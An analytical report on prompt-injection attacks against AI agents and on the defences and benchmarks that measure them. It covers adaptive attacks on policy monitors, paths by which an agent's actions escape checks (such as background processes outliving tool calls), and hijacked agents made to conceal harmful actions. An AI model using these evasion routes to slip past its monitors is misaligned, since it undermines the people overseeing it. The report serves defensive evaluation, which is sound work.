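Adaptive attackers had already broken most of twelve published defences that relied on the model or on detection. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues, who build their own security tools on the same principle as Progent, then tested it independently with a different model.

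They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each task with every attack for its application, and ran the test three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task to try to get the model to write rules that allowed it. The table gives average attack success rates, with one attempt per case in each run.

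| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The office tasks lower every average because this agent ignored the attacks in them even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

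Narisetty and colleagues call their result "one small-scale data point". They tested one defence on a weak model, using a single attack template they wrote by hand. They suspect that its milder wording persuaded the agent less often. If so, the 2.6% may partly reflect a weak attack. They did not use software to optimise the attack. They also did not try attacks that use only permitted actions, which are the hardest for a policy monitor to stop, as the invoice email shows.

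Progent also had much larger drawbacks here than in the original paper's tests. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Using such a small model to write the rules may explain part of the drop in completed tasks.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, call this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. They overlook the attacks tried in the Progent paper, but their claim fairly reflects how little evidence there is.

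### Who writes the rules and labels the data

For their experiments, Costa and colleagues assigned one of three rules to each of 27 tools by hand. A company whose employees keep connecting new tools would have to assign a rule to each one. Progent has a language model write the rules, which it can adapt to each task. Narisetty and colleagues object that rules written by a model are hard to verify, so this approach makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet, even though the code that enforces the rules is simple.

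When a model wrote Progent's rules, most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions made them look relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to spot these attacks without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When the researchers used that knowledge to write the rules themselves, the attack success rate fell to zero.

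Labels can be wrong too. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't have a list of where attackers will write. The researchers also assumed that only an email's sender and recipients were allowed to read it, although people often forward emails. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data with no label, so one forgotten label could let a stranger's text through as if the user had written it.

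FIDES and Progent both treat the user's message as trusted, including any text pasted into it. Pasted text is also a weak point of Claude Opus 5.5, so the model and the rules could fail on the same message.

### Leaks and harms without a forbidden action

Information can leak through what an agent does as well as through what it sends. If an agent replies to a stranger only when the mailbox contains a letter from the tax office, even a blank reply reveals that the letter exists. FIDES tracks data that moves directly, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn a limited amount. Stopping this completely would mean blocking nearly every outside action once the agent had read anything private, which they consider too restrictive. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrated two indirect leaks in its own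 system.

Some attacks succeed without the agent taking any action. The false notice that made Milliman's travel assistant say rival hotels had lost their licences would have passed all three systems, because the assistant only had to repeat it. CaMeL and Progent leave such attacks out of scope. FIDES keeps the untrusted label on the text, so an application could at least warn the user.

A related attack persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several legitimate options. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests because booking a different hotel is within the permissions the task requires. That is reasonable in a test of least privilege, but the agent would still book the user into the hotel the attacker chose.

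### Actions that no rule checks

Anderson's first requirement was that the monitor check every access. Toyoda and colleagues examined how far agent controls meet it. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server, a program the agent starts or a direct internet connection. They worked out which paths a control can check from each of eight positions, four of which appear in the table.

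| Where the control sits | Paths it always checks | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 of 15 | Full content of tool requests |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other internet access blocked | 3 of 15 | Full content of tool requests |
| Inside the harness | 5 of 15 | Tool names, their inputs and the session |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 | Files and connections, but not which tool call caused them |

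Five paths escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to reach files or the network. One is a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. Toyoda and colleagues classified more products as gateways, which check the fewest paths, than as any other kind of control. They place CaMeL, FIDES and Progent inside the agent's own process, where a control checks five of the other paths.

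These counts come mostly from analysis, as the researchers tested only four of the paths, using 15 actions. With a gateway and the harness's own permission checks both switched on, eight of the 15 actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, missed eight of the 15, including every tool call, because it watches only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. The study measured only whether a control checks an action, so a badly written rule could still allow a harmful action that was checked.

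The gaps matter most for agents that can run code, since many unchecked paths begin with a program the agent starts. An email assistant that can only read, search and send has far fewer ways around its monitor. For agents with more freedom, Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining checks inside the harness with monitoring in the kernel. Setting this up may take some work, since ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

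## The case that these tools give false assurance

Strict permissions protect a company only if it sets them, and some researchers think guardrails and automated red teaming tools make that less likely. Sander Schulhoff, whose HackAPrompt contest collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models, makes this case in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He argues that attackers have more prompts to choose from than anyone can test, so a high blocking rate won't stop someone who keeps trying. He also argues that automated red teaming breaks every model, so customers learn little from its findings. In his view, companies buy a filter anyway, feel safe and neglect permissions.

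Schulhoff illustrates this with a sales story he calls "somewhat speculative". A company's head of security hires a vendor, whose red-teaming software gets the company's chatbot to produce hate speech. The alarmed customer then buys the same vendor's guardrail. In a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, Schulhoff blamed such sales mostly on ignorance of how AI differs from ordinary software. He has a commercial interest too, since his organisation sells red-teaming courses and private testing.

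### More attacks than anyone can test

Schulhoff estimates that a model like GPT-5 accepts 10^1,000,000 different prompts, any of which could be an attack. A filter that stopped 99% of them would still let through 10^999,998. He told Lenny's Podcast that the number of attacks tested to support a vendor's 99% claim is "not statistically significant".

Nobody can draw a random sample of the attacks a filter will face, because attackers search for the ones that get through. Vendors usually test a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to beat other models, and it naturally does well. Schulhoff makes this point about sampling, but also argues from the number of possible attacks, which is a weaker argument. If a filter stopped 99% of a random sample of 1,000 attacks, its true rate would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure, however many attacks existed. Opinion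 polls work in large countries for the same reason.

Two groups have tried to prove that no guardrail can cover every attack. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. However, the unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof concerns the length of the programs that can output a given prompt, not whether a guardrail would block that prompt. A guardrail that rejected everything would let no attack through, so a proof of impossibility also has to consider the harmless text that a guardrail should allow.

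In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on any program that would do harm when run is not, at least in the idealised form they study. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

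This is a sound objection to any vendor that promises to catch everything. But the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so it doesn't show that guardrails fail in practice. A guard's mistakes could all be on texts that nobody is likely to send. Amer and colleagues also prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if it sees every action, can stop any of them, and has a decidable list of what to forbid. A ban on emailing unapproved addresses meets the last condition.

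Blue41, a vendor, also favours checking actions. It recommends watching for abnormal behaviour because such behaviour looks the same whatever the attacker wrote. The number of possible attacks is therefore a much stronger argument against text filters than against checks on actions, although an attack that uses only ordinary actions could get past both.

### A high blocking rate and a patient attacker

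In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is "deeply suspicious" of vendors who claim to catch 95% of attacks, because a patient attacker will look for the other 5%. The best evidence for this objection is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Adaptive attackers defeated most of the twelve published defences it covered more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success near zero.

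Schulhoff co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for his essay. But several of his co-authors work for companies that sell AI agents, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in 2026.

The study shows that fixed tests had badly overstated how well these defences worked. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a later paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li, supports this finding. It presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker sees how an agent responds and changes its approach over several rounds. The attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time on its first turn, so a test that stopped there would have made every agent look safe.

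The study is weaker evidence of what a defence is worth to a company. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence could be beaten, and did not study how hard that was. They also warn against comparing the twelve results, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks. Four of the twelve defences were stand-alone detectors like those companies buy, and only one of these, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary. The results therefore can't show how commercial products rank, but they give a vendor no reason to assume that its own product is an exception.

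Pelaseyed (2026), a co-founder of the agent security company Superagent, calls most guardrails "security theater" but defends the idea of using them. He blames generic, static products that ignore what a particular agent does. A filter designed for one agent may well do better, but a vendor would need to test it against adaptive attackers to show that.

None of the twelve defences in the study was a policy monitor. Progent is a policy monitor, and it held up in a small adaptive test. The study also predates the 2026 models, which resist many more attacks, although a stronger automated attacker has since hijacked some of them. In March 2026 Willison was still "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI". In June he wrote that the developers' training did seem to make attacks much harder, but he still prefers sandboxes.

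Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors limited but useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Schulhoff replies that filters don't deter attackers. In his contests, people who faced a guardrail kept trying until they got through, even if it took a bit longer. But contestants come to break that particular system. A criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies has less reason to persist with a protected one.

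The extra time can also help the defender. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a practitioner's guide by manveerc, argues that a model's imperfect resistance gives other safeguards time to catch what gets through. It also recommends recording every action with the input that preceded it, so that investigators can reconstruct attacks and spot slow ones that span several sessions. A filter's alarms can add to that record, but they give defenders time to make a repair only if someone reads them and can act. A filter that silently discards hostile messages is therefore much less useful than it could be.

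Vassilev accepts that some attack will always work, but his conclusion is almost the opposite of Schulhoff's. He wants defenders to keep searching for new attacks and update their guardrails against each one, since an attack that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. He also wants them to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Like OpenAI, he hopes to make attacks too expensive, as he told NIST, but he doesn't estimate what they cost today. He also notes that attackers soon reuse a weakness found in one company's system against others that share it, which spreads the cost of an attack over many victims.

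Filters help least against careful attackers. OpenAI says that "AI firewalling", which tries to classify incoming text as either an attack or ordinary content, usually misses fully developed attacks. Recognising such an attack is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter may therefore block most of the attacks a company receives and still miss one written specifically for that company.

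### A test that every product fails

Schulhoff counts more than 2,000 automated red-teaming systems and says nearly all of them work against any model or defence. Most companies build on models from the same few developers. If a test makes a company's chatbot produce hate speech, it shows something already known about the underlying model, and a competitor's chatbot would probably have failed too.

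A customer learns more when the tester examines what a hijacked agent could do with the company's tools and data than when the tester only checks whether someone can make the model misbehave, since the result of that check is predictable. The agent's possible actions are much harder to know in advance, as the needless database permission in Milliman's travel assistant showed.

Schulhoff largely agrees. He advises companies to red-team the systems they deploy, concentrating on the connection between the model and other software, and he thinks model developers should find out the worst their models can do. But he objects to testing the model alone for a customer who can't retrain it.

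On Lenny's Podcast, he gave the example of MathGPT, a website that solved maths problems by having a model write code and running it on the site's own server. An outsider got the model to write code that revealed the site's secret access key. Running the code in an isolated container would have protected the server whatever the model wrote. Tracing where the code ran would have led directly to this fix, which is more useful than finding only that the model could be tricked, since that is true of every model.

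Red teaming can be useful even when the tester always succeeds eventually, because if the tester needs more attempts after a repair, the repair helped. Schulhoff suggests asking what would happen if a vendor ran its red-teaming software against its own guardrail, and predicts that the guardrail would break. A buyer could ask the vendor to run that test and report how many attempts it took to break the guardrail.

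A buyer should be especially wary of a clean report from software alone, because Nasr and colleagues found people more effective than automated attackers.

### What filters may displace

Schulhoff's most serious charge is that guardrails "likely make you overconfident in your security posture". He bases this claim about how companies behave on the sales story and his experience of the industry rather than a survey. People who work in AI security have also told him that many products' evaluations are poor or misleading and rely heavily on English, although attackers often translate their prompts. He doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check how common the problem is.

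Some incidents show how a filter could distract from a badly chosen permission. In June 2026 Willison described how attackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. A prompt-injection filter would have had little to flag in such a request. The mistake was giving the chatbot the power to make that change. By mid-2025, Willison had collected more than a dozen cases in which researchers showed that an AI product could leak private data. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data leaked.

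A long run without serious attacks can give false assurance, just as a reassuring test can. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, warns that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He compares this to the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations that ignore safety rules without consequence gradually come to treat doing so as normal.

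Claude Code's auto mode is a recent test of the argument. After the commissioned evaluation found no successful injections, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the three abilities that the Frontier Model Forum warns against combining. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that month Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three of five runs of his main attack. Five runs are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that the evaluation's zero success rate did not hold for every attacker. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

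Auto mode is also a poor example of a filter replacing a stricter control. It mostly replaced approval requests that users nearly always granted, and developers can still run it inside a sandbox.

Companies also have reasons besides filters to avoid strict permissions. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests so that a hijacked model has fewer ways to leak data. Willison welcomed it because its rules don't depend on a model's judgement, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less capable. Many companies would probably give their agents broad permissions for the same reason, even if nobody sold guardrails.

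### Agreement and disagreement about strict permissions

The sceptics and those who favour strict permissions both expect attackers to fool the model eventually, and neither group accepts a high blocking rate as a guarantee. Schulhoff tells companies to assume that a user can make an AI system leak any data it can reach and take any action it can take. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in November 2025, makes a similar assumption. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, it limits an agent to two of three risky properties in a session, much like the Frontier Model Forum's advice.

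Both groups also prefer controls that engineers can check. Schulhoff says that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". Fixed rules do contain mistakes, but engineers can correct them. In July 2026 Willison described a gap in the rule that limits which web pages Claude can open. Anthropic closed it by withdrawing the permission that had created it, which blocks that route whatever an attacker writes. Retraining a model can't guarantee that a route is blocked, although the falling attack rates of 2026 suggest that retraining can achieve more than Schulhoff's slogan implies.

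David C and the Frontier Model Forum would keep the filters and use them alongside firm limits. Schulhoff sees little use for them in companies, except perhaps for narrow jobs such as stopping a chatbot from discussing competitors, though he does value products that monitor AI systems or help with compliance. A cheap filter that stops careless attackers is worth having if the company would set the same permissions without it. Schulhoff's case is strongest when buying a filter leads a company to give its agent more access. A study could check whether this happens by comparing the permissions companies set before and after the purchase.

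Schulhoff is also less confident about what permissions can achieve. His essay originally claimed that CaMeL fails when an agent needs to both read and send email. In February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised the system and that the attack he described doesn't work against it. His practical objection, that most engineering teams lack the time or skill to build something so complex, still stands.

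He also thinks these attacks are not a concern for 99% of deployments, because a chatbot without tools or access to other people's data can do little harm. Advocates of strict permissions could accept that for a chatbot that has neither, but Meta's chatbot could change who controlled an account.

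## What test results say about real risk, and who checks them

A company can look up the permissions it has given an agent, but it is harder to find out how often an attacker could hijack the agent. For that, the company usually relies on an attack success rate that the model's developer published. The risk to a user depends on how many attacks reach the agent, what share of them succeed and how much damage each success does. A published rate estimates only the share that succeed, and only for one set of scenarios, one kind of attacker and a fixed number of attempts.

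### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how often attackers succeeded when given one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, gives the figures for all five models in the chart. The figures are out of date because newer models resist far more attacks, but they still show how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

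The attacks came from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan took them from a public arena where experts refine attacks on the strongest models, and kept those that worked on several models. Narisetty and colleagues cite the figures as results for coding, but the benchmark tests tool use in general. Anthropic reported one set of results for indirect injections alone and another for indirect injections combined with direct injections and jailbreaks. The chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which could mean either set.

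The table compares the reported rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each model's one-attempt rate and k is the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, ten independent attempts would give 1 − 0.953^10, or 38%.

| Model | One attempt, reported | Ten attempts, formula | Ten attempts, reported | Hundred attempts, formula | Hundred attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
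| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99.9% | 72.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |

The formula overestimates attack success for every model, most of all for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts. This is probably because attacks succeed on easy scenarios within a few attempts, so further attempts on them add nothing, while attacks on the remaining scenarios keep failing.

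A simple example comes close to the reported numbers. Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never succeeds in the other 37%. The overall success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures would also fit, and similar attacks that tend to fail together would have the same effect. The scenarios where none of these attacks worked may still be vulnerable to others.

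In this example, a company whose agent resembled the easy-to-attack scenarios would face a 79% chance of at least one hijacking after 20 hostile messages, while one whose agent resembled the hard scenarios would face almost no chance. The 4.7% average matches neither company's risk, and neither could tell from it which kind of agent it had.

The same model had very different results on another test. In coding scenarios, with Opus 4.5 reasoning before it acted, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of cases when it had 200 attempts. On the other benchmark, an attacker's chance of success was 63% within 100 attempts.

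### Attackers who learn between attempts

The ART figures come from a fixed collection of attacks, so they can't show how much an attacker gains by adjusting to the agent's replies. *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measures that gain.

Jain and colleagues gave an attacking model up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker kept a record of what it had tried and how the target had responded, but the target started each round afresh, like an assistant that opens each email in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

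In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the success rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and they were still rising when the contests ended. The formula for independent attempts would have predicted no successes against the first two models.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. In three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. With the same 15 attempts but no record of them, it succeeded in none. Applying the formula to a one-attempt rate therefore overestimates the success of a persistent attacker who works through a fixed list and underestimates that of one who learns.

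An agent's memory can also help the defence. In another comparison, attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the target started afresh and in 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. Developers decide whether a deployed agent keeps such a memory, and most published attack success rates don't show how much it matters.

Models can also have opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, but when the researchers repeated a scenario in which the target had to protect a password, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Opus 4.6, 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 against Gemini. In a scenario with a forged claim of authority, they succeeded in 26 of 60 against Gemini, 1 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus 4.6. A company choosing a model for an agent that handles passwords would learn little from the overall ranking.

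Jain and colleagues warn against treating their results as general rankings. Most combinations of attacker, target and scenario were tested in only five contests. The targets had no working tools, so an attack succeeded when the target wrote a forbidden statement or decision, rather than when it stole a file. The attacking models also refuse to write some attacks that a person would try.

### What large public contests found

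*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In a typical scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

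Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. But Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini failed at least once in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Models that scored better on a hard science test were not reliably more resistant, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

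Jain and colleagues also ran a contest in which participants submitted programs instead of typing attacks. All the programs ran on the same small open model.

| | Gray Swan's contest | Jain and colleagues' contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 464 people | 21 attacking and 20 defending programs |
| Models attacked | 13 | 1 |
| Scenarios | 41 | 21 |
| Unit counted | One attempt | One contest of up to ten rounds |
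| Number counted | 271,588 | 17,584 |
| Successes | 8,648 (3.2%) | 3,439 (19.6%) |

The two percentages aren't comparable, because an attacker who fails nine times and then succeeds scores 10% in the first contest and 100% in the second.

Gray Swan's contest was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a criminal would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to single-turn attacks. The contest did not allow attacks over several turns, so the bound doesn't cover them. Most of the models, including Opus 4.5, also ran with reasoning switched off. In Anthropic's own computer-use test, Shade's attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 within 200 attempts in 28.6% of scenarios with reasoning off, and in none with it on.

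Participants also chose their own targets and methods, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence the attacks, and most models faced a similar number of people. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the rates.

### What counts as a success

An attack success rate also depends on how the testers define success. In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the action, and every score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

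Concealment is worth testing because a user who sees no sign of trouble won't try to limit the damage. But sending away the tax documents is harmful even if the agent admits it. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, the attack passed both judges only 24% of the time, so its 0.5% rate leaves out most of its harmful actions.

The choice of denominator matters as much. Participants could see the reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The contest reports the 8,648 successes as 3.2% of all attempts, but they are 12.8% of submissions.

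Judges also make mistakes. For its 2025 browser tests, Anthropic used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether attacks had worked. The company found that this judge missed almost no real successes but sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the published rates were probably slightly too high. Jain and colleagues used fixed programs and found that these could miss successful attacks in which a model revealed a password while refusing to share it. The earlier abstract of their study, listed by ICML, gives multi-round rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for a set of the same size, slightly higher than in the full paper.

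Even an attack correctly judged successful may fail when repeated. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, 67% of the trials succeeded. One failed rerun after a repair is therefore very weak evidence that the repair worked, and a developer needs to rerun the attack many times.

### Small and ageing sets of scenarios

Most of these benchmarks contain only a few dozen scenarios, and some have fewer. The percentages in Anthropic's 2025 computer-use test correspond to 14 scenarios. In that test, a difference of one scenario made Sonnet 4.5 appear to do worse with safeguards (failing within 200 attempts in 92.9% of scenarios) than without them (85.7%).

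No attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with reasoning in the test's 14 scenarios, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. But if those scenarios were a random sample of everything people do with such an agent, attackers could still succeed in up to 19% of situations, at 95% confidence. VentureBeat reported that a few months later, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against the next model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic had said it would develop stronger attacks, so the higher success rate may reflect a better attacker, a weaker model or both.

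Developers can also train towards a benchmark without meaning to. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the contest attacks on its own models and on open models, so that it can improve their resistance. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the resulting benchmark in their reports. A model trained on earlier attacks will probably do better on a test made from similar ones, but some of that improvement may not carry over to new attacks. Anthropic tries to avoid this in its browser test by using environments that the models never see in training.

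The choice of attacks can also favour a strong model, because people developed most of the benchmark's attacks against weaker models and few against its equals. Gray Swan's contest produced only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 for the benchmark, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A model that took part in the contest is also at a disadvantage, because the collection includes attacks chosen for having beaten it. Anthropic gives this as the reason not to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the others in its July results.

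The obvious remedy is to replace the tests regularly. Dziemian and colleagues plan new contests every quarter, and Anthropic has retired the ART benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum. But each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. For example, the Opus 4.5 figures can't be compared directly with the 2026 results.

### The model and the product

Some published attack success rates are for a bare model, which few people use. Anthropic's July browser results include a test of Opus 5 in Claude Cowork with no safeguards, although that product always has some switched on. Other rates apply only to a particular product. The Decoder reported a zero success rate for browser attacks on Opus 5, but that result required auto mode, and a company that builds its own agent on the same model can't assume it has equivalent protection.

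Safeguards can cut the attack success rate several-fold. Anthropic reports that in a browser test of Opus 4.5, attackers with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with its earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The software around the model also affects the rate, even without a commercial guardrail. In Jain and colleagues' contest, where every defender used the same model, the attack success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending programs.

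Users need the attack success rate for the whole product in the configuration they will run. Developers choosing a model also need the rate for the model without guardrails, because it shows what would happen if an attack got past them.

### What developers disclose

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three leading developers had published about prompt injection for their newest models.

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
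|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for each kind of use | Published | Benchmark scores only | Improvement over earlier models only |
| Effect of repeated attempts | Published, up to 200 | Not published | Not published |
| Results with and without safeguards | Published | Not published | Not published |
| Outside testers | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | More than 400 individual testers | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode |

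Anthropic's disclosure made its model look worse in one respect, because there was no published equivalent of the 78.6% for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3. A buyer who avoided the model with the most alarming published figure would penalise the company that had disclosed the most. But with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped publishing its measure of direct injections, arguing that indirect ones matter more to companies. VentureBeat found the reasoning sound but pointed out that the change made it harder to compare results between years.

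OpenAI has continued to publish scores. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, devotes about two pages to prompt injection. In October, OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-6 Sol, was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The gap matters because indirect attacks arrive through outside text, which agents constantly read. But the meaning of the 97.13% score depends heavily on whether the attacker had one attempt or a hundred, and whether it could learn from its failures.

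Outside testers can supply results that a developer leaves out, as long as they remain independent of the developer. VentureBeat cited Promptfoo's independent evaluation of GPT-5.2, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. In March, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a deal that would end Promptfoo's independence from OpenAI.

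### What government institutes test

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, are government bodies with the expertise to check developers' claims. Both helped build the benchmark that Anthropic adopted in 2026, and members of both co-wrote Dziemian and colleagues' study. The UK institute also helped sponsor and design the contest.

Their involvement makes the benchmark more credible than one that developers had designed alone, though employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are also co-authors. Both institutes received the full set of contest attacks, so they can test a model without relying on its developer. Gray Swan publicly released only the testing software and 95 attacks that had not worked on any proprietary model. It keeps the rest private, which protects users, but offers to run the full benchmark on request.

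An organization can help build a test without certifying the result. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 itself. The UK institute tested that model's hacking skills and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The prompt injection results came from Gray Swan's tools and Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar division. Its table of contents lists outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research under alignment, and another by the UK institute on how easily people can monitor the model, but none under prompt injection.

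CAISI took its most direct public step on agents in January 2026, when it requested information on how to secure them and warned that they "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". The answers could lead to shared standards for testing, but buyers can't use the request itself to judge whether a particular agent is secure.

### Products that nobody has compared by attacking them

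Buyers of guardrails have even less independent evidence than buyers of models. Agent Security Index compares 23 runtime platforms by their focus, free versions, prices, licences and owners. It takes every fact from the vendors' own sites and calls itself "a fact comparison, not a ranking by test score". It also suggests products according to where a company's agents run, such as on employees' laptops or in the cloud. This helps a buyer make a shortlist, but it doesn't show how well each platform stops attacks.

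The July test that Anthropic commissioned came closer to a real comparison, because it put Claude Code and Codex through the same scenarios. But it covered coding agents with built-in checks, not the guardrails that security vendors sell.

A useful comparison would put each guardrail around the same agent, give a trained attacker the same number of attempts against each, and count false alarms on the same ordinary tasks. It would also report scenarios as well as attempts, and be repeated after major updates. The methods exist, and Gray Swan and Jain and colleagues have already done most of this for models, but vendors lack a strong reason to pay for a test that might rank them last.

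### What the new audits would cover

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This follows a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start before they know exactly which standards to apply.

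An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is the first US state law to require this.

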